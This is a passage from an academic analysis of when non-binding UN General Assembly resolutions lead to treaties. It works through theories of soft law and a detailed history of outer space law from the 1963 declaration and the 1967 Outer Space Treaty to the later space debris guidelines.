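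Raustiala suggested that states might choose between binding and non-binding rules for domestic reasons. Treaties often need legislative approval, and campaigners may insist on a "real" treaty. He thought soft law was most common in technical fields where campaigners have little presence. If so, autonomous weapons should attract more pressure for a treaty than satellite debris. In his reply, *Why Isn't There More Soft Law?* (Opinio Juris, 2008), Guzman doubted that there was a puzzle to explain. Non-binding agreements are certainly common. *The Rise of Nonbinding International Agreements* (Bradley, Goldsmith and Hathaway, 2022) drew on two databases with more than 3,000 of them for the United States alone, and it is very unlikely that all of these are precursors to treaties.

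### When powerful states disagree

Much of the earlier literature treated hard and soft law as substitutes or complements. Shaffer and Pollack argue that governments also use one against the other, mainly when powerful states disagree about who should bear the burdens of a rule.

Their argument draws on game theory. Many writers model international agreements as a prisoner's dilemma, in which both sides gain from a deal but each would gain more by cheating while the other complied. Monitoring and penalties can solve that problem. In another game, the battle of the sexes, two powers both want a common standard but each prefers its own. Suppose that agreeing on standard A is worth 2 to the first power and 1 to the second, that agreeing on standard B is worth 1 and 2, and that disagreement is worth nothing to either. Once they have settled on a standard, neither gains by abandoning it. Their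 dispute is over which standard to choose, and better monitoring does not help with that.

Shaffer and Pollack predict that soft law will develop into hard law where powerful states agree on a policy. This happened with protection of the ozone layer and with bribery of foreign officials. In both cases the United States led, the first texts were soft, and binding treaties came after European governments were persuaded of the benefits. Shaffer and Pollack suspect that such cases have misled other scholars, who drew too many of their examples from subjects on which the United States and the European Union agreed.

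When powerful states disagree, theory predicts that each will take the subject to the forum that suits it best. In the film trade, for example, the United States wanted open markets, while the European Union wanted an exception for culture. The 1995 world trade rules required countries to open their audiovisual markets only if they had expressly promised to, but also provided for further rounds of liberalisation. European governments then promoted cultural diversity in other forums. The Council of Europe adopted a declaration in 2000, and UNESCO, the UN's cultural organisation, adopted one in 2001 and a convention in 2005. The convention had the support of 148 countries, and only the United States and Israel opposed it.

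The convention appears to have hardened a non-binding text quickly, despite a leading state's objections, but it contains few firm duties. Its parties can also opt out of its conciliation procedure, which is non-binding anyway. Shaffer and Pollack call it a soft-law agreement "masquerading as a convention". Supporters of a rule may thus get a treaty over opponents' objections without getting a demanding one.

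These examples come from economic regulation, where access to a large market gives the United States and the European Union influence. Market size matters less in weapons technology, where Russia and China are also leading states.

### The sceptical account

Sceptics think that near-unanimous texts usually pass because they require so little. States that have the technology will vote in favour if the wording does not restrict their plans. Raustiala argues that, in agreements generally, powerful states can usually shape commitments to their liking, and the states with the shallowest commitments are the most likely to join. On the sceptics' view, a large majority is a poor sign that states are ready for a treaty, because a more demanding text might lose that majority.

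Sceptics also doubt that compliance alone shows a rule is effective. In earlier work that Shaffer and Pollack quote, Raustiala called a rule effective only if it had caused states to act as they did.

In a stronger version of this account, leading states use resolutions to put off treaties. A government under pressure to negotiate could support a mild resolution and then argue that the Assembly has already dealt with the subject. This is plausible, but the absence of a treaty does not prove that motive, because states may have failed to agree. Better evidence would be internal records, or repeated statements by a leading state citing a resolution as its reason for refusing to negotiate.

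The sceptical account is weakest for resolutions that set demanding rules. Boyle points out that governments may accept more detailed rules when those rules are non-binding, so a resolution can set more demanding rules than a treaty the same states would have signed.

### Technologies that resist rules

These theories are all about states and texts, but the technology may matter too. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argued in 2023 that two properties of a technology affect whether states can agree on arms control. The first is how easily outsiders can tell its military uses from its civilian ones. When this is difficult, states need closer monitoring to detect cheating. The second is how deeply the technology is integrated into the armed forces and the economy. Inspecting a widely used technology can reveal secrets unrelated to the agreement, so states want enough information to catch violations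 without exposing everything else.

| Can outsiders distinguish military from civilian use? | How widely do states use the technology? | Prospects for arms control | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Narrowly | Best | Long-range missiles from 1970 |
| Yes | Widely | Modest, with limited inspections or none | Warships |
| No | Narrowly | Modest, with intrusive inspections | Nuclear technology |
| No | Widely | Worst | Cyber weapons, drones, satellites from 1970 |

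Vaynman and Volpe checked this against 24 weapons technologies, which gave 29 cases because some changed category over time. Of the five cases in the worst category, only biological weapons had a treaty. Long-range missiles were among the technologies that changed category. In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union discussed a freeze on them, but the Soviet Union used the same boosters and sites for its space launches. The Americans wanted inspections, the Soviets refused, and the talks failed. By the early 1970s the missiles stood in hardened silos and looked different from space rockets. The Americans dropped their demand for inspections, and the two countries agreed on limits. The change in the missiles was probably not the only cause, because satellite surveillance had also improved and the two arsenals had become more equal.

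States sometimes sign treaties they cannot verify, such as the biological weapons treaty, which still has no standing international verification system. War on the Rocks, a publication on security policy, attributes this partly to the technology, since a fermenter can produce beer, vaccines or biological agents. Disputes over commercial confidentiality, biodefence and export controls also contributed to the failure of talks on verification. Poor verifiability may therefore lead to a weaker treaty rather than prevent one.

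Watts (2015), in *Regulation-Tolerant Weapons, Regulation-Resistant Weapons and the Law of War*, reviewed attempts to regulate weapons from poison and crossbows to nuclear arms. He identified six criteria for whether a weapon tolerates or resists regulation: effectiveness, novelty, deployment, medical compatibility, disruptiveness and notoriety. Effectiveness bears most directly on new technology, because armed forces are reluctant to give up something that works. But Watts (2016), in *Autonomous weapons*, found that uncertainty about effectiveness also led to resistance. He found that autonomous weapons had features of both regulation-tolerant and regulation-resistant weapons, and concluded that states were unlikely to accept specific rules on them in the immediate future.

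### Seven predictions

Other things being equal, these accounts imply that a near-unanimous resolution is more likely to lead to a treaty under the following conditions.

1. The leading states support a binding rule. This follows from Shaffer and Pollack's argument. What governments say about a treaty is better evidence here than their votes for the resolution, which may cost them nothing.
2. The Assembly, or the parties to an existing treaty, give a named body a negotiating mandate. This prediction comes from UN procedure more than from any of the theories, since somebody has to convene the talks. Most UN treaties will have had a mandate, so the informative cases are mandates that produced no treaty and treaties that states negotiated outside the UN.
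3. A standing body drafts the rules, as in Boyle's nuclear and environmental examples. It can have a text ready when governments decide that they want a treaty.
4. The text is precise, in the sense that two governments would usually agree on whether a given act violated it. On Abbott and Snidal's scales, less then remains to negotiate.
5. States can verify compliance without exposing unrelated military or commercial secrets, as Vaynman and Volpe argue.
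6. The technology has not yet shown great military value. Governments find it harder to renounce a weapon that their armed forces already rely on.
7. States that dislike the text have no rival forum in which to promote a different one, as Shaffer and Pollack's account of forum shopping implies.

These three conditions tend to occur together because leading states that want a treaty will usually also support a mandate and accept precise wording. A case that meets all three may therefore have only one cause, which is that leading states wanted a treaty.

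### Where the theories predict opposite things

The theories differ most sharply on what the votes of leading states mean. For Shaffer and Pollack, agreement among powerful states makes hard law possible. For the sceptic, leading states may vote for a resolution because it leaves them free, and their opposition may show that a text has some substance. One way to decide between these readings is to ask what the text would have stopped the leading states from doing when they voted. The theories also differ on whether early opposition lasts. Constructivists, who hold that states form their interests partly by dealing with one another, expect discussion of a non-binding text to change some governments' minds. Theories that take interests as given predict that governments will change position only when what they stand to gain or lose changes.

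Precision can also make a resolution either more or less likely to become binding. Abbott and Snidal's approach suggests that a precise resolution is closer to hard law. But if Boyle is right that states accept precise terms because a text is non-binding, they may drop those terms when they negotiate a treaty, or the resolution may work well enough that nobody wants a treaty. Vague rules can also become binding. Watts describes how the non-binding Brussels Declaration of 1874 prohibited weapons "calculated to cause unnecessary suffering". The principle entered the binding Hague Regulations of 1899, with slightly different wording in English, although states have never agreed on exactly what it covers.

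A standing body also has mixed effects. It can prepare a treaty, but it can also keep revising its guidelines, which makes a treaty less necessary. If it decides by consensus, a single member can block any binding text. *Collective decision making in international governance* identifies this kind of paralysis as a risk of collective decisions, and soft law as one way to reduce it. A standing body should therefore increase uptake more reliably than it produces treaties.

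The simplest view of military value is that states should limit a weapon early, before anyone depends on it. Watts's work on autonomous weapons suggests that states may refuse limits even then, because the weapon might turn out to be decisive. Abbott and Snidal would expect uncertainty to produce a resolution first and perhaps a treaty later. But if experience ends that uncertainty by showing that the weapon is very useful, the leading states have a new reason to refuse.

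Rival forums may help or hinder the adoption of binding rules. They let a dissatisfied power promote a competing text, as Shaffer and Pollack emphasise. They also let a willing majority leave a body where one objector can block any decision. The majority may then get its treaty sooner, but without the states whose conduct it most wanted to restrict.

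## Outer space, 1961 to 1967: from unanimous resolutions to a treaty

The General Assembly's early work on outer space is the clearest case of a non-binding text on a new technology becoming a treaty. In December 1963 the Assembly adopted nine principles for activities in space. Three years later it approved a treaty that contains versions of all nine. The United States and the Soviet Union, then the only major space powers, supported both texts.

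The record of this negotiation is unusually full. It includes summaries of the debates, both superpowers' drafts, declassified American memoranda and accounts by participants. These sources can show who proposed a rule, whose wording survived and what reasons delegates gave, but not what states would have done without the 1963 vote. The internal papers are mostly American, which makes Soviet motives harder to judge.

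### The first principles, 1961 and 1962

Several of the treaty's main ideas predate the resolutions. In September 1960 President Eisenhower proposed to the Assembly that no state should claim celestial bodies or conduct warlike activities on them. He also proposed a ban on stationing weapons of mass destruction in space, subject to verification, as Galloway recounts in *The United States and the 1967 Treaty on Outer Space* (1997).

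The drafting took place in the UN Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space (COPUOS), which the Assembly made permanent in 1959. The Soviet Union had boycotted a temporary version over its membership. *The USSR and the 1967 Treaty on Outer Space* (Kolosov, 1997) reports that the Soviet Union took part once socialist states held 7 of the 24 seats. COPUOS decides by consensus, so either superpower could block a text.

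Its members agreed at their first meeting, in 1961, on an American draft that became resolution 1721 (XVI). The Assembly commended two principles to states "for their guidance": that international law, including the UN Charter, applies in space, and that all states may explore and use space and celestial bodies but may not appropriate them. Part B called on states to report their launches to the UN for a public register.

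Extending this short list proved difficult. In resolution 1802 (XVII) of December 1962, the Assembly regretted that COPUOS had made no recommendations on legal questions and asked it to continue "urgently" with its work on basic principles, liability for accidents, and the rescue and return of astronauts and spacecraft. By April 1963, COPUOS had received five drafts from four states, according to the Space Studies Institute's *SPS International Agreements*.

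The Soviet draft of that month contained 11 main points. The Press' *Russia Proposes World Space Pact* (1963), a news agency report in a New Zealand paper, lists free exploration, a ban on territorial claims and help for astronauts, all of which the Americans could accept. The draft also condemned the use of satellites to collect intelligence and banned war propaganda from space. Kolosov adds that the Soviet Union wanted only states to operate in space. Two of these proposals conflicted directly with American policy, because the United States already flew reconnaissance satellites and Congress had passed a law in 1962 to create a commercial satellite system.

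### How the two powers reached agreement in 1963

The deadlock ended after relations between the superpowers improved. In August 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. That autumn the Soviet Union told the Assembly that the test ban and the peaceful end of the Cuban missile crisis had created a "favouring wind" for the session. In December Czechoslovakia's delegate told the First Committee that the obstacles to space law had been political and linked to disarmament, and that the test ban had removed some of them.

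American officials saw the same opening. In an internal memorandum that summer, *Further Approach to Soviets on Outer Space Legal Questions*, Cleveland and Meeker (1963) advised Secretary of State Dean Rusk to approach the Soviet Union again. They thought the test ban talks and the Soviet breach with China had improved the prospects. They also wanted to act before COPUOS met in September, because other UN members favoured another attempt and the committee's Austrian chairman might otherwise propose compromises that harmed American interests. Rusk agreed, and parts of the American paper later appeared in the declaration. The decisive bargaining was therefore between two governments, but the UN timetable and the other members gave Washington a reason to start it.

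The first result was resolution 1884 (XVIII) on weapons, adopted on 17 October 1963. In it, the Assembly welcomed statements by both superpowers that they did not intend to station weapons of mass destruction in space, and called on all states to refrain from putting such weapons in orbit or on celestial bodies. Mexico, which introduced the resolution, had submitted a draft treaty on the subject to a disarmament conference earlier that year. The superpowers had therefore announced their restraint before the vote, and they accepted a resolution when a draft treaty was already available.

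On 13 December 1963 the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 1962 (XVIII), the *Declaration of Legal Principles Governing the Activities of States*. UN records list it as adopted without a vote, although the later treaty and most legal writers describe it as unanimous.

According to Kolosov, the declaration left out three bans that the Soviet Union had proposed, on propaganda, private operators and reconnaissance. The Soviet Union did win partial concessions on the first two. The preamble recalls an older resolution condemning war propaganda and applies it to space. Private bodies may operate there, but only with the authorisation and "continuing supervision" of a state, which also bears international responsibility for them. The declaration contains nothing on reconnaissance, where American interests were strongest.

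The Assembly adopted resolution 1963 (XVIII) on the same day. In it, the Assembly recommended considering whether to put the principles into an international agreement "in the future as appropriate", but asked COPUOS to prepare agreements only on rescue and liability.

### What governments thought they had adopted

The Soviet Union wanted something firmer than an ordinary recommendation. In April 1963 its UN ambassador, Nikolai Fedorenko, proposed that all states "adhere" to the declaration, a word diplomats normally use for treaties. But the Soviet delegate advised that month starting with resolutions, which suggests that Moscow was prepared to wait. Czechoslovakia, a Soviet ally, said in December that it would have preferred "a more binding document".

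The United States accepted a resolution and attached legal significance to it. On 2 December Ambassador Adlai Stevenson told the First Committee that the principles "reflect international law as it is accepted" by UN members, and that his country intended to respect them. He then said he hoped the conduct the resolution "commends" would become the practice of all states. He was therefore describing the principles as existing law while speaking of universal practice as something still to come.

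France denied that the declaration was binding. According to the United Nations record of 5 December, the French delegate called the text no more than a "statement of intention" and said that strict legal obligations could come only from international agreements. Argentina supported the text but wanted some concepts defined with more legal rigour. Iran's delegate reported that both superpowers regarded the declaration as only a first step towards a full body of space law.

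Governments disagreed about what they had adopted, but few considered the matter settled. The Institute of International Law (1963), a private association of scholars, had endorsed similar principles and said it would welcome them in a "treaty or declaration". Agreement on the content seems to have been more urgent than the choice of form.

### What changed by 1966

For the next two years the COPUOS legal subcommittee worked mainly on rescue and liability. In December 1965 the Assembly repeated its suggestion about a general agreement in resolution 2130 (XX), again without setting a date. Then the prospect of people on the Moon made the subject urgent. A Soviet probe made the first soft landing there in February 1966, and both powers were preparing to send astronauts.

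On 7 May President Lyndon Johnson called for a treaty on the Moon and other celestial bodies. He wanted free exploration without territorial claims, scientific cooperation, studies on avoiding contamination, help for astronauts, and a ban on weapons of mass destruction, weapons tests and military manoeuvres. On 30 May the Soviet Union asked the Assembly to put a similar agreement on its agenda. The two governments submitted draft treaties in mid-June. In the letter presenting the American *Treaty Governing the Exploration of the Moon and Other Celestial Bodies*, Goldberg (1966) argued that progress in space was too fast to allow delay.

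The best account of the talks is *Negotiating Issues in Forming the 1967 Treaty on Outer Space* (1997) by Paul Dembling, a member of the American delegation to the legal subcommittee. The subcommittee's 28 member states began discussing the drafts in Geneva on 12 July. Dembling recalls that delegations wanted rules in place before the first crewed landing and agreed to concentrate on what was essential and urgent.

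The most obvious disagreement was over scope, because the American draft covered only celestial bodies and the Soviet one covered all of outer space. Several non-aligned and pro-Western delegations sided with the Soviet Union, arguing that some articles would be very hard to apply to celestial bodies alone. The United States accepted the broader scope, and in return the Soviet Union agreed to consider American proposals on reporting scientific results and on access to installations.

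Other disputes took longer:

- **Tracking stations.** The Soviet Union proposed that a country hosting one state's tracking station should have to offer the same facilities to others. The United States and its supporters objected that this would burden the hosts and benefit only the space powers. Dembling calls this the main obstacle to the treaty. In the end, states promised only to "consider on a basis of equality" requests to observe space flights.
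- **Access to lunar stations.** The United States wanted them open "at all times". The Soviet Union insisted on reciprocity and on arranging the time of visits, and the final text requires reciprocity and reasonable advance notice.
- **Reporting.** The Americans sought a duty to report on space activities and the Soviets a voluntary system. The treaty requires states to inform the UN and the public "to the greatest extent feasible and practicable", which leaves each state considerable discretion.
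- **Military equipment.** The Soviet Union obtained a ban on military "installations" on celestial bodies, and the United States obtained permission to use military equipment there for peaceful exploration.
- **Membership.** The Soviet Union wanted the treaty open to all states, including East Germany and Communist China. The United States accepted this on the understanding that joining did not imply American recognition.

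Both drafts included procedures for settling disputes, but earlier sessions had shown that the two sides could not agree on one, and neither insisted on its own. Goldberg told the White House that Soviet proposals that autumn went "a long way to meet our requirements". *Memorandum From the President's Special Assistant (Rostow) to President Johnson* records Goldberg's view that Moscow wanted a good atmosphere for a coming meeting between Johnson and the Soviet foreign minister. If Goldberg was right, wider diplomacy affected the timing.

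The subcommittee settled the treaty's text by 8 December 1966. The Assembly approved it on 19 December in resolution 2222 (XXI), which has the text attached. Sixty states signed the treaty on 27 January 1967, and it entered into force on 10 October.

### The declaration and the treaty compared

The Outer Space Treaty's preamble cites resolutions 1962 and 1884 by number, as the National Security Archive copy shows. The table below compares the operative provisions.

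| Subject | Resolutions of 1963 | Treaty of 1967 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit of space activity | Principle 1: for all mankind | Article I: for all countries, whatever their level of development; space is "the province of all mankind" | Expanded |
| Freedom of use | Principle 2: free to all states on a basis of equality | Article I: adds free access to all areas of celestial bodies and freedom of scientific investigation | Carried over and expanded |
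| Territorial claims | Principle 3: no national appropriation | Article II: the same rule | Carried over almost word for word |
| International law | Principle 4: applies to activities in space | Article III: the same rule | Carried over |
| Private operators | Principle 5: state responsibility, authorisation and supervision | Article VI: the same rule | Carried over |
| Harmful activities | Principle 6: due regard for others and consultation before harmful interference | Article IX: adds duties to avoid contaminating celestial bodies and harming the Earth's environment | Sharpened |
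| Spacecraft | Principle 7: the state of registry keeps jurisdiction; owners keep ownership; finders return objects | Article VIII: the same rules | Carried over with small changes |
| Damage | Principle 8: launching states are "internationally liable" | Article VII: the same rule | Carried over |
| Astronauts | Principle 9: "envoys of mankind", with rights to assistance and return | Article V: adds mutual help between astronauts and a duty to report dangers to them | Sharpened |
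| Weapons of mass destruction | Resolution 1884: states should not place them in orbit or on celestial bodies | Article IV: parties undertake not to do so | Carried over in binding form |
| Military use of celestial bodies | No specific rule | Article IV: peaceful purposes only; no bases, weapons tests or manoeuvres | New |
| Observation of space flights | No rule | Article X: equal consideration of requests | New |
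| Information on activities | No rule in the 1963 texts; launch reports under resolution 1721 | Article XI: wider reporting, where feasible and practicable | Mostly new |
| Visits to stations on celestial bodies | No rule | Article XII: open to other parties on a basis of reciprocity | New |

The largest legal change is that the treaty binds its parties, while the declaration offered only guidance. The treaty also has clauses on amendment and withdrawal, which a resolution does not need.

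Some of the treaty's provisions were imprecise even though they were binding. During the American ratification hearings, Senator Albert Gore asked whether Article I required the United States to share its communications satellites with every country. Goldberg replied that it did not, and the Senate's foreign relations committee recorded the same understanding. Goldberg also told the senators that the word "province" came from the 1963 declaration. Galloway points out that the declaration does not contain the word, so even a negotiator's account of a phrase's origin needs checking against the texts.

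The treaty also left most military uses of space unrestricted. It bans weapons of mass destruction in orbit, but its rule on exclusively peaceful purposes covers only the Moon and other celestial bodies. The United Nations record of the First Committee's final debate, on 17 December 1966, shows that India, Mexico, Kenya and the United Arab Republic (Egypt) objected to this gap. India's delegate also complained that some people read "peaceful" as merely "non-aggressive". All four states still accepted the treaty. This outcome partly fits the sceptical account of resolutions, since the superpowers gave up weapons they had said they did not intend to deploy and kept their military satellites. The ban on military bases on the Moon and the right to visit stations there were more demanding, though neither power yet had a base or station there to close or inspect.

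### The three later conventions

Some principles became treaty law in two steps, first as a short article of the Outer Space Treaty and then as a detailed convention. The intervals below run from the first relevant resolution to the date each convention opened for signature.

| Subject | First resolution | Convention | Opened for signature | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rescue and return | 1962 (XVIII), December 1963 | Rescue Agreement | April 1968 | 4 years 4 months |
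| Liability for damage | 1962 (XVIII), December 1963 | Liability Convention | March 1972 | 8 years 3 months |
| Registration of launches | 1721 B (XVI), December 1961 | Registration Convention | January 1975 | 13 years 1 month |

Counting to the Assembly's approval of each text instead would shorten the intervals by two to four months.

Rescue was the easiest subject. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev had proposed an agreement to President Kennedy in March 1962, and the subcommittee had almost agreed on a draft by October 1965. Kolosov (1997), in *Background and History of the Outer Space Treaties*, attributes the agreement's quick completion to its humanitarian purpose and the lack of controversy between the superpowers. Many COPUOS members also hoped that completing the agreement would speed up the liability talks.

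Liability took longer to settle because it involved money and the power to decide claims. The 1963 declaration and the 1967 treaty both make launching states "internationally liable", a phrase that does not specify whether a victim must prove fault. India had wanted "absolutely liable" in the treaty and called the adopted wording vague. The 1972 convention made launching states absolutely liable for damage on the ground and to aircraft in flight, so victims of such damage need not prove fault. Kolosov describes two other disputes. In the first, some developing countries proposed a ceiling on compensation too high for launching states to accept, and the negotiators eventually set no ceiling. The second concerned the commission they created to decide claims, whose decisions bind the parties only if both have agreed to that. The Assembly approved the convention by 93 votes to none, with 4 abstentions.

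States reported their space launches voluntarily for more than a decade before a treaty required them to register launches. The reporting began in 1962 under resolution 1721 B. A Soviet letter of 4 December 1963, which the UN issued as *Information Furnished in Conformity with General Assembly Resolution 1721 B (XVI)*, shows the system in use. But compliance was incomplete. In June 1963, the United States had complained that the Soviet Union had failed to register six launches. France proposed a registration convention in 1968 and submitted a new draft with Canada in 1972. Once the convention was in force, its parties had to register their launches.

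In 1963 the Assembly asked for agreements on rescue and liability but only suggested considering a general treaty. But states completed the general treaty first, because both superpowers wanted it before a Moon landing. The Assembly's mandate kept the subcommittee working on rescue and liability, although it could not make governments settle the details of liability.

According to Galloway, all three conventions succeeded because they dealt with real and imminent problems, helped spacecraft operate successfully, built on agreed principles, and avoided the larger economic and philosophical disputes that later surrounded the Moon Agreement of 1979. These reasons are plausible, but she identified them after the conventions had succeeded, and three related agreements from one committee are limited evidence for a general rule.

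### Did the declaration help to cause the treaty?

Kolosov thinks agreement on the treaty would have been "hardly possible" without the declaration. Sweden's delegate was more cautious in 1966. He said the treaty showed that negotiating a declaration of principles first "could sometimes be valuable", and he thought resolutions 1962 and 1884 had provided a good basis.

The drafting history gives this view some support. Dembling reports quick agreement on Articles I to III, which largely codified the declaration's first four principles. Negotiators essentially repeated Principle 8 on liability and "hardly touched" the problems behind it. The longest disputes concerned tracking stations, access to installations and other matters the declaration did not cover. If the subcommittee had had to draft every article from scratch, it might not have finished in the five months between July and December.

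The declaration, however, contains only principles that both superpowers could accept in 1963. Those principles would probably have been easier to negotiate in 1966 even if the Assembly had never voted on them.

The evidence that the declaration affected the treaty's scope is stronger. Johnson's proposal of May 1966 concerned the Moon and other celestial bodies, and did not mention liability, private operators or the ownership of spacecraft. The treaty covers all three, in language close to that of the 1963 declaration. Kolosov also argues that the Soviet draft, with its wider scope, was closer to what the Assembly had recommended. Delegations that wanted a broad treaty thus had an agreed text to cite, and the United States gave up its narrower approach. The evidence is not conclusive, because the recorded argument over scope was mainly practical, Johnson's proposal was a short public statement,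 and work on a separate liability convention was already under way.

The first argument that superpower interest was the main cause is timing. The Assembly suggested a general agreement in 1963 and again in 1965, but neither suggestion led to a draft treaty. Two drafts appeared within six weeks of Johnson's statement. When negotiators finished the text, Johnson (1966) said that progress had "commenced on May 7 of this year", with his own request. He had an obvious motive to claim the credit, but his date matches the sequence of drafts. Governments said they acted in 1966 because of the coming Moon landings and the danger of an arms race in space. The American statements, at least, show no sign that support for the 1963 resolution had made it embarrassing to refuse a treaty.

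The two powers had also shown that they could make such treaties without an Assembly declaration. In 1959 they and ten other states signed the Antarctic Treaty, which reserves the continent for peaceful purposes, sets aside territorial claims and allows inspections. Negotiators copied several of its ideas into the space treaty. These included the bans on military bases and manoeuvres and the opening of stations to visitors, which were among the main additions to the 1963 principles.

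The resolutions may even have delayed a binding rule on weapons. Mexico had a draft treaty on orbital weapons in 1963, but the Assembly adopted a resolution instead. However, there is no evidence that the superpowers were ready to sign a treaty then, and verification was a serious difficulty. Verification still worried the Senate in 1967, because the right to visit stations did not extend to objects in orbit. Rusk had to assure senators that the United States could monitor a weapons system in space by its own means.

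Even without the declaration, the United States and the Soviet Union would probably have concluded some treaty before landing people on the Moon. Both had strong reasons to rule out territorial claims and military bases there, and both could accept these limits because they didn't affect existing satellites. The declaration probably made the treaty broader and the negotiation shorter. Without it, a first treaty might have covered only celestial bodies and weapons of mass destruction, leaving liability and private operators to later agreements.

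## Space resolutions after 1967: why most stayed non-binding

The last UN space treaty to win wide acceptance, the Registration Convention, opened for signature in 1975. COPUOS kept drafting rules under the same consensus procedure, and the General Assembly kept adopting them, but nearly all the later texts are still non-binding. These texts and the early treaties came from roughly the same forum, so it is harder to explain the difference by UN procedure. But the subjects, the technology and the committee's membership also changed over those years, so the comparison can't isolate a single cause.

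### The Moon Agreement of 1979

COPUOS completed one more treaty, the Moon Agreement. COPUOS members approved the text by consensus, and the Assembly adopted it without a vote in December 1979. Only 18 states ever joined, and 17 remain after Saudi Arabia's withdrawal took effect in January 2024. By comparison, the 1967 Outer Space Treaty has more than 110 parties. The United States, Russia and China have not joined the Moon Agreement, while France and India signed it but never ratified it.

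Much of the Moon Agreement repeats or expands the 1967 treaty. The dispute was about Article 11, which declares the Moon and its natural resources the "common heritage of mankind". Parties undertake to set up an international regime for mining when it is about to become feasible, and to share the benefits equitably. In the United States, the L5 Society, a group that wanted to build settlements in space, campaigned against the agreement because it expected such a regime to deter private investment. No president has sent the agreement to the Senate. Congress instead passed a law in 2015 that recognises American citizens' ownership of the resources they extract in space. Since 2020 the United States has also promoted the Artemis Accords, which are non-binding principles. The signatories, now more than fifty, affirm that extracting resources is not in itself a territorial claim.

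The Moon Agreement had unanimous support and became binding law, but it binds almost none of the states that could mine the Moon. A count of treaties alone would therefore overstate its success. Both superpowers let it pass in 1979, when lunar mining was a distant prospect, but neither was willing to ratify it. A government's failure to object to the consensus was poor evidence that it would accept the treaty's obligations.

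### Four sets of principles, 1982 to 1996

The Assembly first adopted space principles over American opposition on the subject of satellite television. By the early 1970s, engineers expected satellites to broadcast directly to homes in other countries. In 1972 the Soviet Union proposed a convention that would have required the receiving state's consent and allowed that state to act against illegal broadcasts, even in space. That year the Assembly asked COPUOS to draft principles with a view to an international agreement, and only the United States voted against. American officials objected that a right of consent would let governments censor foreign broadcasts.

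Ten years of talks in COPUOS did not settle the question. Developing and socialist countries then took a text directly to the Assembly, which adopted it as resolution 37/92 in December 1982 by 107 votes to 13, with 13 abstentions. The United States, Britain, West Germany and Japan, among others, voted against it. Under its principles, a state planning a broadcasting service should notify the countries it intends to reach, consult them if they ask, and start the service only on the basis of agreements or arrangements.

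No treaty followed, and satellite television spread across borders without a general system of consent. In 1989 the Council of Europe adopted a convention that guarantees freedom of reception among its parties, which is nearly the opposite of requiring consent. Governments worried about foreign signals already had protection under the binding Radio Regulations of the International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency that coordinates radio frequencies. These regulations required broadcasters to limit the radiation that spills over other countries unless those countries agree. The majority that won the 1982 vote gained little control over conduct because the United States and other Western countries that built and financed such satellites had rejected the central rule.

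COPUOS returned to consensus for remote sensing, the observation of the Earth from space. Argentina, Brazil and other countries had wanted the right to approve images of their territory, or at least the release of those images to others. The United States had published images from its Landsat satellites since 1972 and would not accept a veto. Resolution 41/65, which the Assembly adopted without a vote in December 1986, gives the observed state a right of access to data about its own territory, on a non-discriminatory basis and at reasonable cost, but no right to refuse. Its principles apply only to sensing for natural resources, land use and environmental protection, so they do not cover military reconnaissance.

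The access rule has had some uptake. A 1992 American law requires private operators of imaging satellites, as a condition of their licence, to offer any country's government unenhanced data about its territory on reasonable terms. This is close to the UN wording, although American policy had favoured open access to Landsat data well before 1986. The rule probably entered national law easily because the leading operator already followed something like it.

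The principles on nuclear power sources grew out of an accident in January 1978, when Cosmos 954, a Soviet satellite with a nuclear reactor, broke up over northern Canada and scattered radioactive debris. Canada claimed about six million Canadian dollars for the clean-up, and the Soviet Union paid three million in 1981. COPUOS took until 1992 to agree on the principles, which the Assembly adopted without a vote as resolution 47/68. Under the principles, launching states should carry out a safety assessment and publish it before launch, keep reactors in orbits high enough for radioactivity to decay, and warn other states if a nuclear-powered object is about to fall.

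The United States joined the consensus but said the safety provisions were not yet clear or technically sound enough to guide the use of such sources. Under the resolution, COPUOS was to reopen the principles within two years, but it has never revised them. In 2009 a COPUOS subcommittee and the International Atomic Energy Agency issued a separate safety framework, which is also voluntary. The Soviet Union launched its last reactor-powered radar satellite in 1988, four years before the vote, so the resolution cannot have ended those flights. Chernobyl led to a treaty on the notification of nuclear accidents, but no treaty followed the serious accident in this case, perhaps partly because the Liability Convention already gave Canada a basis for its claim.

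The last set, resolution 51/122 of December 1996, dealt with sharing the benefits of space activity. Some developing countries had sought firm commitments on access to technology. The Assembly instead adopted, without a vote, a declaration that leaves states "free to determine all aspects" of their participation in international cooperation. A government could hardly violate such a rule, and it is difficult to name any decision that a space agency made differently because of it. The sceptics' explanation of consensus fits well here, since states stopped objecting once the demands for firm commitments were dropped.

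These four texts are 30 to 44 years old, far past the ten years after which it is fair to conclude that a text has not led to a treaty.

### How the debris guidelines entered national rules

The guidelines on space debris show how much a non-binding text can achieve without becoming a treaty. COPUOS agreed on seven of them in 2007, and the Assembly endorsed them that December in resolution 62/217, again without a vote. Under the guidelines, operators should limit the debris they release in normal operations, prevent explosions and collisions, avoid deliberately destroying spacecraft, and remove rockets and satellites from busy orbits at the end of their missions.

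The COPUOS guidelines were based on a more technical set published in 2002 by the Inter-Agency Space Debris Coordination Committee, whose members include NASA and its European, Russian, Chinese and Japanese counterparts. The 2002 set recommended that objects leave low orbit within 25 years of the end of their mission, but the COPUOS text gives no number of years. The Assembly described the COPUOS guidelines as reflecting existing practice and invited states to apply them through national mechanisms.

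Several states did so by making debris plans a condition of permission to launch or operate:

- The US Federal Communications Commission, which licenses commercial satellites, had required applicants to disclose their debris plans since 2004. In 2022 it shortened the limit for leaving low orbit from 25 years to five.
- France passed a space operations law in 2008, and its technical regulations of 2011 made disposal within 25 years a legal requirement.
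- The International Organization for Standardization published ISO 24113, a standard on debris mitigation, in 2010. European space agencies and companies then adopted it for their own projects, so a manufacturer may have to meet it under a contract even where no regulator requires it.

The American regulator has also penalised a breach. In 2023 the company Dish admitted that it had retired a television satellite about 122 kilometres above the geostationary belt, the ring of orbits in which satellites stay over one point on the equator. Its approved plan called for 300 kilometres, and the company paid 150,000 dollars for the breach. The case is good evidence that a debris rule can have legal consequences, but the duty came from an American licence, and American debris standards predate the UN guidelines.

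Compliance has been higher where it is easier. The European Space Agency's yearly estimates show that most operators of geostationary satellites try to move them out of the way at retirement, which uses little fuel. For much of the 2010s, however, at most about a fifth of the satellites in low orbits too high to decay naturally cleared the region successfully. Compliance has since improved. According to the agency's 2025 report, about 90% of rocket bodies left low orbit within 25 years, and about 80% met the newer five-year standard.

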